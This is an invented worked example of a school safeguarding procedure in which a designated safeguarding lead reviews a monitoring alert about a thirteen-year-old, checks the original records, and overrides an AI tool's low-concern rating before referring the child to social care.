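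This example is invented and is not official advice. At 8.50 on a Tuesday in December, Keira, who is thirteen, types to a friend in a shared document: "dont want to go home tonight hes back". The monitoring software sends an alert at 9.05. The school has set up its system to show the DSL Keira's words first, and the AI's label and advice only after the DSL has recorded her own view. If the words had suggested immediate danger, the DSL would have rung the police or children's social care at once and filled in the form later.

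| Time | What the DSL reads | What she writes | What she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.05 | Keira's words and the messages around them | "Afraid of someone at home? Could be a brother, could be serious. See her this morning." | The deputy and head of year, who also got the alert: "I'm dealing with this. Have you done anything yet?" |
| 9.15 | The original file, oldest entries first, including a police notice from three years ago about violence by her mother's partner | "He may have come back. Leaning towards a referral." | Keira's tutor: "Have you noticed any change in her?" |
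| 9.30 | The AI output: "Low concern, family disagreement. Tutor to check in." It also lists three recent visits to the medical room. | "Disagree. The summary leaves out the police notice. The medical visits were new to me, and I've checked them in the log." | Herself: "Is there a fact here that I didn't have?" |
| 9.45 | Nothing, because she is listening to Keira | Keira's exact words: "He came back Saturday. Mum said not to tell anyone." | "What's been happening at home?" and "What are you worried about tonight?" |
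| 10.15 | The local threshold document | Her decision to refer, with reasons | Children's social care: "Who will make sure she is safe when school ends at 3.10?" and "Is it safe to tell her mother?" |

The DSL makes the referral by phone at 10.20. She writes in the record: "Keira is afraid of her mother's former partner, who came back on Saturday. Police reported violence by him three years ago. The AI tool rated the case as low concern. I overrode it because its summary omitted the police notice. I used its list of medical visits after checking the log." She adds the name of the social worker and a note to ring again at 1pm if nobody has confirmed a plan for the end of the day.

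The deputy reviews the case after the referral, so that her review does not delay it. She reads the original material that afternoon, without seeing the AI output or the DSL's decision, and writes down what she would have done. She and the DSL compare notes the next day. If the DSL had been inclined to close the case, the deputy would have read it first.

Getting from the alert to the referral took 75 minutes. A DSL could not spend that long on every alert, but most would end at the first step, when she sees that the words come from an English essay.

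The procedure also has to work when the software is right. Suppose the file contains no police notice, and Keira says with a groan that "he" is her brother, who is home from university and has taken back the bedroom she had moved into. Her mother complains about the same argument when the DSL rings. The DSL agrees with the label and writes: "Low concern. 'He' is her brother. Keira and her mother told me so separately." The case then joins the others, and the deputy will pick a few of them to reread at the end of term.
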